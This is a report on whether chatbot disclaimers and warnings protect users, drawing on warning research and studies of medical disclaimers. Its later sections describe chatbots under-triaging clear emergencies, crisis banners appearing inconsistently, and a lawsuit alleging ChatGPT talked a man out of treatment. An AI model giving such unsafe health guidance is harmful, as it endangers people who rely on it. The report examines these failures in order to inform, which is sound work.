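# Do disclaimers and warnings protect users of conversational AI?

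## What chatbot warnings say and what they are for

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot answer questions in ordinary language, and some of their answers are wrong. The companies that run them tell users that the answers may contain errors, that the software is no substitute for a doctor or a lawyer, and that they are talking to a machine. A growing number of laws require such notices. The notices protect users only if they change how people behave. Researchers have studied for decades whether warnings do this, mostly with consumer products and only recently with chatbots.

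Many people now ask chatbots about their health and may need protecting. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 32% had used an AI chatbot for health information or advice in the past year, 29% for their physical health and 16% for their mental health. When KFF (2026) asked about regular use in May, 29% reported consulting AI on health at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, puts the share of US adults who ever use chatbots for health at 34%, close to KFF's 32%.

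Kikuchi and colleagues found that 25% of adults use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. If a chatbot wrongly plays down chest pain, it can lead someone to stay home. In the March poll by KFF, 58% of those who had asked AI about physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, and 42% of those who had asked about mental health followed up with a mental health professional. For many of the others, the chatbot may have been the last source of advice they consulted. About one user in five gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for using AI, and nearly as many had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. A notice telling these people to see a doctor directs them to care they already had trouble getting or paying for.

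### The notices in use

The most familiar warning is the accuracy notice, which stays on the screen whatever the conversation is about. OpenAI's version, "ChatGPT can make mistakes", appears at the bottom of the window. In *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist*, Reinecke doubts that such a notice is enough, because fluent conversation makes the software seem humanlike and people trust a humanlike speaker more readily.

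A warning inside the answer can be better timed, since it need appear only when the topic calls for it. It is usually a sentence such as "this is not medical advice", followed by a suggestion to see a professional. Google has said that its AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, "will inform people when it's important to seek out expert advice". In *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, the Guardian's Gregory disputed how well the company does this on health questions.

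An AI disclosure is a notice that the user is talking to a machine, and some laws now require one. It can be a sentence at the start of a chat or a permanent label. The experiment in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) used a banner that stayed above the conversation throughout. Such a disclosure gives no information about whether a given answer is right.

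Crisis referrals point a user who mentions suicide or self-harm towards human help. In its transparency note for Copilot, published on a support page, Microsoft (2026) urges anyone with such thoughts to "please seek professional help" and adds that Copilot can find crisis resources nearby. Within a chat, a referral typically appears when the user's words trigger it, often with a helpline number.

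People also accept risk notices at sign-up, usually as part of the terms. Users who accept OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) agree that "Output may not always be accurate" and that it is no substitute for professional advice. They also agree to evaluate each output for accuracy before using or sharing it, which is hard for someone who asked because they did not know the answer.

A provider can also send an alert to an intermediary, someone other than the user whom it expects to act on the warning. A parent, for example, might receive a message that a teenager's conversations suggest a risk of self-harm. Doctors can fill the same role. For ChatGPT for Healthcare, OpenAI's *Service Terms* require the customer to verify the information and exercise independent professional judgment. Medicine has long used this arrangement. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, US drug makers can meet their duty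 to warn patients by adequately warning the prescriber.

### Limiting liability and protecting the user

A disclaimer limits what the provider promises or takes responsibility for. A warning is meant to change what the reader does by stating a hazard, its consequences and how to avoid it. People use the two words interchangeably, and a single sentence can serve both purposes, but a disclaimer succeeds if it holds up in a dispute, whereas a warning has to reduce the number of people harmed.

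The Copilot consumer terms that took effect in October 2025 show how far a warning's wording can be from its purpose. Microsoft (2025) states that Copilot is "for entertainment purposes only", that users should not rely on it "for important advice", and that they use it at their own risk. Directly below, the company disclaims every warranty and has users agree to cover its losses from claims arising out of their use. Yet Microsoft's transparency note of August 2026 lists research, shopping and file analysis among Copilot's intended uses. Readers cannot learn from the entertainment clause which answers are dangerous or what to do about them. Elsewhere in the terms, Microsoft gives the usable advice to check information before making decisions or acting, but does not mention what might happen to someone who doesn't. ITPro reported that the company has since confirmed that the entertainment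 wording needs updating.

*Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) begins with a 2024 study in which ChatGPT answered that the antiviral Paxlovid does not interact with verapamil, a heart and blood pressure drug. In fact, ritonavir, one of Paxlovid's components, slows the breakdown of verapamil, and blood pressure can drop dangerously. The paper also cites a 2024 survey of 2,406 US adults, in which nearly a third of those who used ChatGPT for health information had changed their medication because of it. Today's models may well get this particular question right, but the example shows what a patient would need a warning to say. "This chatbot can miss dangerous drug interactions. Taking these two together could make you collapse. Ask a pharmacist first" would give the patient that information, which "Use at your own risk" leaves out even in large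 type.

OpenAI's policy revision in late 2025 fits the same pattern. The company barred the use of its tools for tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. The law firm Baker Donelson wrote that people could still ask the model medical and legal questions, and interpreted the change as an attempt to limit liability. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* called it "just a shift in liability". OpenAI said that it had not changed the model's behaviour, and if so, any protection had to come from people reading the new text.

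Companies do cite these texts when they are sued. After the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, the company argued in November 2025 that he had broken its terms of service. TechSpot reported that it also cited the clause against relying on output as a sole source of truth. According to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI cited the "at your sole risk" clause in the same filing and stated that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. That count comes from the defendant, and one case cannot establish how often crisis referrals work. If it is accurate, though, Raine died despite being repeatedly directed to seek help.

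Disclaimers can also fail to protect companies legally. Etkin and Joralemon note that in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a US federal court held in May 2025 that a chatbot can count as a product in a design defect claim, whatever the company's terms of service disclaimed. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) discusses a case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's misleading answer, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

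### Why warning comes last

Safety engineers deal with hazards in a fixed order. They remove the hazard if they can, put a guard between it and the person if they can't, and warn about whatever danger is left. For example, the maker of a caustic drain cleaner could switch to a mild ingredient, fit a child-resistant cap, or print a warning label.

The order depends on how much each measure requires of the people at risk. A mild cleaner burns nobody, including a toddler who cannot read. A cap stops most toddlers if an adult closes it. A label leaves the caustic liquid in the bottle and helps only if people read it, take it seriously and comply every time they use the bottle.

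Chatbot makers have the same choices. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish system-side responses, which reduce wrong answers before anyone sees them, from user-side responses, which try to change how people treat the answers. System-side responses include retrieval, in which the software draws its answer from verified documents, and human review of some outputs before they go out. Disclaimers, labels and source citations are user-side responses. Microsoft describes similar layers for Copilot: classifiers screen the user's prompt, many answers draw on web search results, and reminders in the interface that Copilot can make mistakes cover some of the remaining errors. For the Paxlovid question, removing the hazard would require a model that reliably gets drug interactions right. A guard might be a filter that holds back any answer about combining medicines until the software has checked it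 against an interactions database. If neither exists, or both fail, the remaining protection is a line of text telling the patient to ask a pharmacist.

Designing out hazards and guarding against them will both sometimes fail. Microsoft concedes that its models are probabilistic and that its mitigations may occasionally let harmful material through. A company could remove the medical hazard by refusing every medical question, but this would most hurt people without a doctor, and Etkin and Joralemon say such patients are not wrong to ask. More accurate models don't fully solve the problem either. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which lay people assisted by leading models identified medical conditions less often than the models did on their own, and no better than people using their usual resources. The benefit of the models' accuracy was lost in the exchange between person and model.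 Warnings will therefore be needed as long as people ask chatbots for advice, but the engineering order, which puts warnings after design changes and safeguards, rules out using a warning in place of a fix the company could have made.

### From seeing a warning to avoiding harm

A warning protects users only if it leads to five outcomes: they see it, understand it, believe it, act on it, and avoid the harm. The line "ChatGPT can make mistakes" could fail the patient with the two prescriptions at any of these steps. She may never look at the bottom of the screen, where the line appears. She may take "mistakes" to mean wrong dates and arithmetic errors, not a missed drug interaction. She may understand the warning but think this answer is too fluent and specific to be one of the mistakes. She may believe the warning and still not call the pharmacist because it is Sunday. If she does call, the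 pharmacist still has to catch the problem.

Losses compound from one stage to the next. If four in five people get through each of the five stages, which would be a good result for a line of small print, only about 33% (0.8⁵) get through them all. These numbers are invented, and real people can skip stages. For example, someone might ring the pharmacist out of habit, without having believed the notice or even seen it. But a high score at an early stage, such as the share of users who remember a warning, is still weak evidence of protection, because many of those users may be lost at later stages.

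A general warning that chatbots make errors may be less persuasive to regular users, because they are more likely to trust themselves to spot the errors. In KFF's May poll, 69% of those who use AI for health at least monthly were confident that they could tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot, compared with 51% of those who use it occasionally or never. The poll did not test whether they could.

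The fourth outcome, acting on the warning, can be described in terms of reliance, which means acting on what the chatbot said or using it to make a decision. Less reliance is not automatically better. If a chatbot gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, a warning that frightens people into ignoring all 100 saves them from 10 errors but also deprives them of 90 good answers. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the chatbot when it is right and not when it is wrong. A notice with the same wording under every answer doesn't help the user tell which answers are right.

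Verification means checking an answer against another source, whether or not the check finds the error. Blanchard and colleagues therefore separate attempted from successful verification. The patient who looks up verapamil on a website that doesn't mention Paxlovid has verified the answer but is in as much danger as before. They also distinguish verification from skepticism, the recognition that an answer may be wrong or need checking, because people can doubt an answer and still follow it. Surveys make these distinctions less clearly. The 58% of users who saw a provider after asking AI about their physical health may have gone to check the chatbot's answer, or may already have had an appointment.

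Nearly every study that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed measured reliance, but few measured skepticism directly. When a study without a direct measure of skepticism finds that a warning didn't change reliance, readers often can't tell whether people overlooked the warning, disbelieved it, or checked the answer and missed the mistake.

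## What decades of research on product warnings found

Psychologists and safety engineers have tested warnings on solvents, medicines and cigarettes for decades, and many of them sort their findings with the communication-human information processing (C-HIP) model. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) presents the model as a chain in which a source sends a message through a channel to a receiver, who must notice the message, understand it, hold beliefs that fit it, feel motivated to comply, and act. *A Communication--Human Information Processing (C--HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* (Conzola and Wogalter, 2001) organises the evidence on workplace warnings around the same model. Researchers mainly use it to diagnose why a warning doesn't work, by checking each stage of the chain.

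### Where the chain breaks

A warning's source is whoever issues it. In the alcohol studies that *Warnings and Disclosures* (Andrews, 2011) covers, people detected a warning faster when it included the words "Government Warning". Small print that names no issuer lacks this advantage. The channel also mattered, as people remembered alcohol warnings better when they heard them, with or without pictures, than when they only saw them on video.

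The receiver must first notice a warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes an earlier experiment in which Whalen and Inkpen asked 16 people to browse the web normally and tracked their eyes. None of them looked at the padlock icon that showed whether the connection was secure. The icon was in plain view, as a chatbot's accuracy notice usually is.

Looking at a warning doesn't guarantee understanding it. Friedman and colleagues showed people screenshots of websites and asked whether each connection was secure. Many couldn't tell reliably, even though the question directed their attention to security. Jackson and colleagues asked 27 people to sort 12 websites into real and fraudulent ones. A special indicator for sites with a verified owner didn't help them spot the frauds.

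A warning that people have read and understood can still fail to persuade them because of what they already believe. Andrews reports that frequent drinkers, the people most at risk, are likely to know about the text warnings on alcohol but find them less believable than occasional drinkers and non-drinkers do.

Motivation to heed a warning depends partly on what a person has to lose. Schechter and colleagues had 57 people log in to a bank's website and showed them all the same warning that the browser could not confirm the site's identity. Some used their own passwords, with real money at stake, and others played a role with fake ones. Overall, 53% clicked through the warning, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did.

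People also don't always respond to warnings the way they say they will. Sunshine and colleagues surveyed 409 people about similar browser warnings, and fewer than half said they would continue to the website. In a follow-up laboratory study with 100 participants, between 55% and 90% continued to their bank's site, depending on the browser. Part of the difference may come from the laboratory setting, where people tend to feel safe, but it is still a good reason to distrust studies that measure only intentions.

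### Multiplying the stages

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of users notice a warning, 80% of those understand it, 70% of those believe it applies to them, and 50% of those comply. Then about 17% of all users comply (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.168). Of every 100 users, 40 don't notice the warning, 12 notice it but don't understand it, about 14 understand it but don't believe it applies to them, and about 17 believe it applies to them but don't comply.

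If a designer enlarged the text until 90% of users noticed it, compliance would probably rise to less than the 25% that these figures imply, because the stages are not independent. People who overlooked the smaller text may have been in a hurry or already sure that the product was harmless, which would also make them less likely to comply after reading the warning. If 10% of these people get through the remaining stages once they notice the warning, compared with 28% of those who noticed the smaller text, compliance would rise to about 20%.

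Later stages in the chain can also affect earlier ones. Someone who believes that a product is safe has little reason to look for warnings on it, so beliefs can affect what people pay attention to. Wogalter and colleagues also point out that a warning can remind people of a known hazard even when they no longer consciously read it. The multiplication is therefore a poor way to predict the effect of one improvement.

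### What the pooled studies found

Experiments on warnings use different products, people and instructions, so researchers pool their results statistically in meta-analyses. Cox and colleagues published one in 1997, covering 15 studies and 79 experimental conditions with controls, with safe behaviour as the outcome. According to Andrews, warnings increased safe behaviour among both students and non-students, but compliance varied a great deal and warnings backfired in a few studies.

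Argo and Main (2004) used more than 44 studies to examine what makes warnings more or less effective at each stage. People paid more attention to warnings that were vivid or placed on the product itself, and to warnings on products they were less familiar with. None of the factors examined changed comprehension, which suggests that colour and borders are unlikely to make a confusing message clearer.

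In *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017), Purmehdi and colleagues assembled a larger collection of 243 effect sizes from 66 articles. They measured effects as correlations (r), where 0 means the warning made no difference and 1 would be a perfect relationship. They separated labels meant to make people use a product less or stop, such as those on cigarettes, from labels about using a product safely, such as an instruction to wear gloves.

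| Outcome | Labels for cutting down or stopping (r) | Labels for safe use (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | .32 | .35 |
| Comprehension | .37 | .29 |
| Recall | .31 | .32 |
| Judgment | .22 | .21 |
| Behaviour | .18 | .39 |

Labels about cutting down or stopping changed comprehension most and behaviour least, roughly as one would expect from the chain. Converted into a difference between two equal groups, their effect on behaviour is about 0.37 standard deviations (d), which is between small and medium. Labels about safe use instead changed behaviour most, with a d of about 0.85, and people's judgments least.

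The column shows behaviour changing more than judgment, which shouldn't happen if each stage had to succeed before the next could begin. One explanation is that different studies measured different outcomes, so the column doesn't follow one group of people through every stage. Another is that people follow an instruction on a label, such as to wear gloves, without thinking any harder about the chemical. Either way, surveys of how dangerous people consider a product may underestimate a warning's effect on behaviour, and comprehension tests may overestimate it.

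A chatbot warning such as "Check this dose with a pharmacist" lets people keep using the chatbot with a precaution, much like a product label that says to wear gloves. Following "Do not use this for medical advice" means giving up something they find useful, and the results for cigarettes and alcohol suggest that fewer people will do so. The comparison with gloves is loose, because checking a medical answer usually takes more effort than putting them on.

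### Effort and the example of others

Researchers use "cost of compliance" to mean the time, effort or money it takes to follow a warning. In *Warning compliance*, McKenna (1988) gave participants a chemistry task with a written warning to wear a safety mask and gloves, and varied how much effort this took. Fewer participants complied when the effort was high. Sometimes a second person was present and either followed or ignored the warning. Participants tended to copy that person, whether compliance was easy or hard.

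Wogalter, Allison and McKenna (1989) tested a warning outside the laboratory by posting a sign on a door warning that it was broken and could injure people. The sign had almost no effect on people who came to use the door unless another door was only a few feet away. Similarly, signs about eye injuries increased goggle use among racquetball players only when goggles were available right beside the courts.

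The danger was easy to understand and the precaution was familiar, so these people did not need a better-written sign. A few feet of walking made the difference in whether they complied. A warning to see a doctor is far harder to follow for the chatbot users in KFF's polling who couldn't afford or couldn't get an appointment, and clearer wording won't make it easier.

One result conflicts with these findings. In Andrews's summary of Argo and Main, compliance was higher when compliance costs were higher, and also when people were more familiar with the product. But this meta-analysis compares studies that differ in many ways at once. Burdensome precautions may be more common with obviously dangerous products, and people may comply because of the danger, despite the burden. McKenna varied the effort while keeping the task and the warning the same, so that experiment is better evidence about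 the effect of effort.

In the pooled data, Purmehdi and colleagues also found a correlation of .33 for social influence, but only .12 for how often people were exposed to the label. A workplace can use social influence by having supervisors wear their goggles. Most people use a chatbot alone, so usually nobody is there to set an example.

### Familiarity and habituation

People who know a product well notice fewer of its warnings, comply with them less often and see less danger in the product, according to experiments that Wogalter and colleagues reviewed. People are more likely to notice a warning the first time they use a product than when they later switch to a similar one. An injury can restore some caution. In one study, people who had been hurt by a consumer product, or knew somebody who had, said they would take more precautions.

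Habituation, the loss of attention to a warning after seeing it repeatedly, starts early. For *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply by the second exposure and kept falling after that.

A weaker brain response does not necessarily mean riskier behaviour, so Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), followed 102 students for three weeks. Every weekday, the students installed and ranked apps on their own phones. Before each download they saw a list of the permissions the app required. The researchers had told them to reject any app that required one of four dangerous permissions, including charging purchases to a credit card and recording through the microphone at any time, and the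 students had passed a quiz on which permissions were dangerous. Each student saw about 71 warnings on average, and roughly a third of these were for risky apps.

The students rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing, with new colours, symbols and animations, still rejected 76%.

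Lack of knowledge can't easily explain the fall, because the students still rated their concern about the dangerous permissions at 6 out of 7 on average when the experiment ended. Some may have sensibly relaxed after installing a risky app and seeing nothing bad happen. But the apps were equally harmless in both groups, so the 21-point difference between the groups came from the changing appearance, which kept people reading.

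In a separate brain-imaging experiment, Vance and colleagues found that attention to warnings partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline over a working week. Rotating warnings can help. Wogalter and Brelsford found in 1994 that people learned more about the hazards of alcohol from labels that changed than from a single fixed label.

Habituation also spreads from one kind of message to another. The three experiments in *The Fog of Warnings* showed that people who grow used to ordinary notifications also pay less attention to security warnings, possibly even when they can tell the two apart. Krol and colleagues saw something similar in a laboratory study, where 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download. Of those, 56% later blamed their daily exposure to warnings in general. *The Fog of Warnings* recommends making warnings look different from notifications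 or require a different action.

### Browser warnings outside the laboratory

By 2013 many security researchers had concluded that warning computer users was pointless, and their laboratory studies supported that view. In one study, 15 of 22 people quickly dismissed a browser warning without reading it, and only one could later say what it had been about.

Akhawe and Felt then measured how people responded to browser warnings at home and at work. They counted more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome, using data from people who had agreed to share statistics. Users continued to the site after only 7.2% of Firefox's warnings that a website might install malicious software, and after 9.1% of its warnings about suspected phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In Chrome, the rates were 23.2% and 18.0%.

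Users responded quite differently to warnings that the browser couldn't verify a site's identity. Firefox users continued past them in 33.0% of cases, and Chrome users in 70.2%. These warnings often appear because an honest website has set up its security badly, whereas nearly all malware and phishing warnings are correct. Firefox also stopped warning users about a site once they had accepted it, while Chrome repeated the warning on each visit, so its users may have learned to dismiss it. Part of the difference also comes from which warnings were counted, since Chrome didn't let users bypass its warnings on some important sites. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers.

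The malware warnings filled the whole page and interrupted what people were doing, which seems to matter a great deal. Egelman and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to 60 people and compared warnings that interrupted them with one that didn't. In Internet Explorer, 90% of those who saw the passive warning fell for the phishing, compared with 45% of those who saw the interrupting one. Nobody who saw Firefox's interrupting warning fell for it. These differences are large, although the groups were small.

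The field data also show that laboratory results can mislead in both directions. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated an earlier laboratory study, more than 40% of their participants said the setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe or wanted to finish the task. Such behavior makes warnings look less effective than they are. Role-playing can have the opposite effect. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) reports a test in which researchers sent realistic phishing emails to people's real inboxes. Among those who opened the email, 48.9% clicked the link without a security cue and 37.2% clicked with one. The cue had made a bigger difference when participants were only playing a role.

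### Cigarette packs

Tobacco kills nearly six million people a year, according to a World Health Organization figure cited in Noar (2020), and governments have put more work into cigarette warnings than into almost any others. The WHO's tobacco treaty requires large, clear, rotating warnings. They must cover at least 30% of the pack's main surfaces and should cover half or more, according to a National Academies review of the evidence. The treaty permits pictures but does not require them.

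Adding pictures has made cigarette warnings more effective. In a randomised trial published in 2016, Brewer and colleagues put either pictorial or text-only warnings on adult smokers' packs. Smokers who got the pictures were more likely to try to quit during the trial and to have stopped by the end. Most people in both groups kept smoking, but the result is still a substantial success for such a cheap measure against such an addictive habit. The trial also avoids a common complaint about warning research, because it measured what smokers did rather than what they intended to do.

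Studies have also linked stronger warnings on tobacco packs to more attempts to quit and lower consumption. These are associations, and countries that strengthen their warnings may also be taking other measures against tobacco. In a meta-analysis of 23 experiments with more than 16,000 people, Grummon and colleagues concluded that sugary drink warnings could deter consumption.

Researchers are less certain why the pictures work. Smokers already know that smoking is dangerous, so new information can't be the whole explanation. In a later analysis, Brewer and colleagues found signs that pictures work by drawing attention, provoking fear and disgust, and making smokers think about the warning and the harm. Andrews likewise reports that more graphic pictures are associated with stronger intentions to quit. Putting the warning on the pack also helps, because someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a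 day handles the pack more than 7,000 times a year, each time when deciding whether to smoke.

Fear alone is not enough to make a warning effective. Researchers who study frightening messages distinguish the threat from a person's sense of being able to do something about it, which combines the belief that the recommended action works with the belief that one can carry it out. Andrews considers both parts neglected, and mentions a stop-smoking phone number as the kind of solution a warning can offer.

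Alcohol labels had a weaker effect. Six months after they appeared in the United States, drinking during pregnancy had declined by a small but statistically significant amount among women who were already light drinkers. The finding doesn't extend to heavier drinkers, whose babies were in more danger.

Chatbot makers can't simply copy cigarette warnings, because a chatbot warning has to leave people willing to use the correct answers. A cigarette warning can succeed by frightening people away from all cigarettes, since every cigarette does harm.

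### The case against warnings

Some researchers doubt that warnings protect people. In 1984 McCarthy and colleagues reviewed about 400 articles on warning labels and found no scientific evidence that a label measurably increases a product's safety. They also found some evidence that labels have no measurable effect on behaviour.

Later research has answered earlier doubts about whether warnings change behaviour. Most of the controlled experiments that Wogalter and colleagues cite appeared after 1984, and the meta-analyses by Cox and by Purmehdi both found that warnings change what people do. Effects on safety are harder to measure, because an experiment can count how many people put on gloves, but injuries are too rare to show up in a study of a hundred students. Andrews encourages researchers to use accident data, with adequate controls and proof that people saw the warning, and notes that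 many studies don't measure compliance at all. Studies of browser warnings come closest to measuring safety, because a person who leaves a malicious website has also escaped the hazard. For most consumer products, the evidence that labels prevent injuries is still much thinner than the evidence that they change behaviour.

McCarthy and colleagues also had a point about ordinary warnings, very few of which have been tested, as Wogalter and colleagues admit. The successes in the literature come mostly from warnings that researchers designed carefully and compared with alternatives, so they are weak evidence that a sentence drafted by a legal department works equally well.

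The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue more broadly against mandated disclosure, meaning laws that require businesses to give people information before a decision, as with loan documents, consent forms and terms of service. Lawmakers like these rules because they cost the government little and few people object to them. Each rule looks reasonable by itself, but together they produce more disclosures than anyone could read, and most people would rather not read them. Many who do read them lack the background to use what they learn. Requiring a disclosure can also reduce the pressure on lawmakers to do something more effective.

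Green and Armstrong (2012), in *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising*, reached a similar conclusion on a narrower subject, finding no evidence that such disclaimers benefit consumers. Andrews disagrees about warnings and disclosures in general, and considers it a misconception that people mostly ignore them or do the opposite. In Andrews's view, they can work if designers consider the audience, its existing beliefs, the message and how it is delivered. Andrews concedes that they cannot make up for a flawed design, and that their effects may fade without reinforcement.

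The two sides are partly talking about different things. Ben-Shahar and Schneider are most convincing about long documents that people must study to make an unfamiliar decision. The terms that chatbot users accept at sign-up fit that description. A browser's malware warning, by contrast, requires almost no study. It concerns one website, appears when the user is about to open it, and lets the user leave with one click.

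Their argument about accumulation is harder to rebut, and experiments on habituation support it. A legislature that requires one more notice tends to count the few seconds it takes to read, but it should also count the attention the notice takes away from every other warning on the same screen.

### When warnings work

The content of a warning has to be specific. Designers of warnings recommend including a signal word such as "danger", the hazard, its consequences and the way to avoid it, except for any element that the others make obvious. Wogalter and colleagues contrast "Severe lung injury can result" with the vaguer "You could be injured". Explicit warnings lead people to see more danger, intend more caution and use more protective equipment. Andrews reports that people understand general advice such as "consult your doctor" less well than more specific information, but disclosures of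 ten words or fewer do better than longer ones. A designer therefore has room for perhaps one hazard and one action, and must know which hazard the reader is facing.

For a warning to work, the action it recommends has to be easy and inexpensive, and people have to believe that it will help. If the safe alternative is far away or expensive, making it easier to get will often protect more people than rewriting the warning. A company can, for example, put goggles beside a racquetball court.

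Warnings also work better when people have heard the message before. Purmehdi and colleagues found a correlation of .49 when a wider communication campaign had prepared people for the label, higher than the correlation for any individual outcome of labels. Labels are much better suited to reminding people of a danger that a teacher, a doctor or an advertisement has already explained than to explaining it for the first time.

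Finally, a warning has to appear close to the hazard in time and place, and rarely enough that people still pay attention to it. When Frantz and colleagues attached a warning to the filing cabinet that people were working with, 98% noticed it. Browsers achieved something similar by checking each address against a list of dangerous sites and showing a warning only when there is a match. With a chatbot, the hazard is a particular wrong or dangerous answer, so the warning would have to appear beside that answer and not beside most others.

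## Whether the warning appears when it is needed

Some chatbot notices are always present, like the label on a bottle of drain cleaner. The line at the bottom of ChatGPT's window is one example. Other warnings appear only in some conversations. The model may or may not write "I'm not a doctor" in its answer, and a crisis banner appears only if a classifier, a separate program that screens conversations for signs of danger, detects a risk. These warnings can be missing when users most need them. They can also become less frequent as a conversation grows longer, or the chatbot can contradict them.

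### Medical disclaimers in the answers

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often chatbot answers include a medical disclaimer. They collected 500 health questions from popular internet searches, 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results. They also used 1,500 medical images, 500 each of mammograms, chest X-rays and skin conditions. In early 2025 they put the questions to 17 language models and the images to 14 model versions that can interpret pictures, three times each.

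The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the one 2022 model to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models. For images, it fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models.

The decline is clear, but some of the figures are uncertain. The starting figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. The final figure for images is hard to reconcile with the results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to 27% of its mammogram answers and 69% of its chest X-ray answers, and a simple average of the four 2025 models is about 10%. The researchers also used the models through the developer interface (API), so they would not have seen any notices that the companies' own apps display around an answer.

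Disclaimers were rarest on topics where a mistake could easily be dangerous. Across all models and years, they appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment, but only 4.8% of those about emergencies and 2.5% of those about drug safety and interactions, the category that includes the patient's question about Paxlovid and verapamil.

However, Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements that the model is not a medical professional or that its answer is no substitute for one. They did not count "I suggest you consult your physician", which is arguably more useful because it tells the reader what to do. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) counted both in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. In July 2025 they gave four models 227 real queries from patients with undiagnosed symptoms. Of the 908 answers, 97% indicated that the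 person should consult a professional, and the advice was more urgent when the case was.

Both studies tested xAI's Grok 3. It gave no disclaimers in the first, but in the second, 89% of its answers told people to see a professional, either unconditionally or urgently. The comparison is rough because the queries differed, but a model can evidently omit disclaimers and still refer people to professionals, and the referral is probably more useful to most patients.

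Nobody appears to have repeated the full test on models from 2026. The closest study is *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models including ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on questions about low back pain. Disclaimers appeared in 82.8% of the text answers but only 28% of the answers about images. ChatGPT 5 Plus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 Expert included none in their answers about images, although each model answered only five image questions.

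### The emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, a team at Mount Sinai in New York had tested it (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). They wrote 60 cases and ran each in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and sex, the obstacles to getting care, and whether the patient repeated someone else's mistaken view of the symptoms. Three doctors had rated the urgency of each case on a four-step scale, from "monitor at home" to "go to the emergency department".

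In 33 of 64 answers about clear emergencies (51.6%), ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. These answers left out the warning the patients needed, which was to go to the emergency department. In one asthma case, ChatGPT Health described a blood gas reading as an early sign of failing breathing but then discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

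Those 64 answers came from only four cases of two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further 128 answers about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, the chatbot never recommended too little urgency. It seems to be weaker at emergencies that depend on how an illness is likely to progress, and 51.6% is a poor estimate of its error rate for emergencies in general.

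The team also tested 14 cases in which the patient described suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's banner linking to the 988 crisis line appeared in four of them, but in none of the 160 answers for the other ten. It also appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had, even though having thought of a method would suggest greater clinical risk. For one man, the banner appeared all 16 times when the researchers described only his symptoms, but never when they added normal blood test results, which were irrelevant to his risk.

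According to Digital Health Insights, OpenAI welcomed the research but objected that people are meant to use the tool over several messages, adding details as it asks for them. The study required a verdict after one message. The researchers replied that their cases were clearer than what most patients would type.

A later test on other models partly supports OpenAI. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the original cases, because the researchers could not get ChatGPT Health in their region. On the four emergency cases, the models recommended too little urgency 17% of the time with the original prompt, which made them choose one of four letters. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's own words, the figure was 21% if the models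 still had to choose a letter and 50% if they could answer freely.

Every one of those free-text "misses" included advice to be seen the same day, and most of the free-text answers to these cases added a condition, such as going to the emergency department if a ketone test was high or the patient couldn't do one. A doctor who reviewed a sample considered such advice safe and did not share the original study's conclusion that the asthma patient needed the emergency department. The 51.6% therefore depends heavily on how the researchers asked and scored the question. A drawback of conditional advice is that the patient has to take a measurement and interpret it before acting.

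Neither OpenAI's objection nor the new test explains why a blood test result would remove a crisis banner. The product has also changed since January. CBINEWS's *OpenAI推出ChatGPT健康功能，次日即被诉要求下架* (2026) reports that OpenAI rolled out Health in ChatGPT on newer models in July, a day after a former pastor, Scott Winters, sued the company. He alleged that ChatGPT had talked him out of seeking treatment. No published retest shows whether the banners now appear more consistently.

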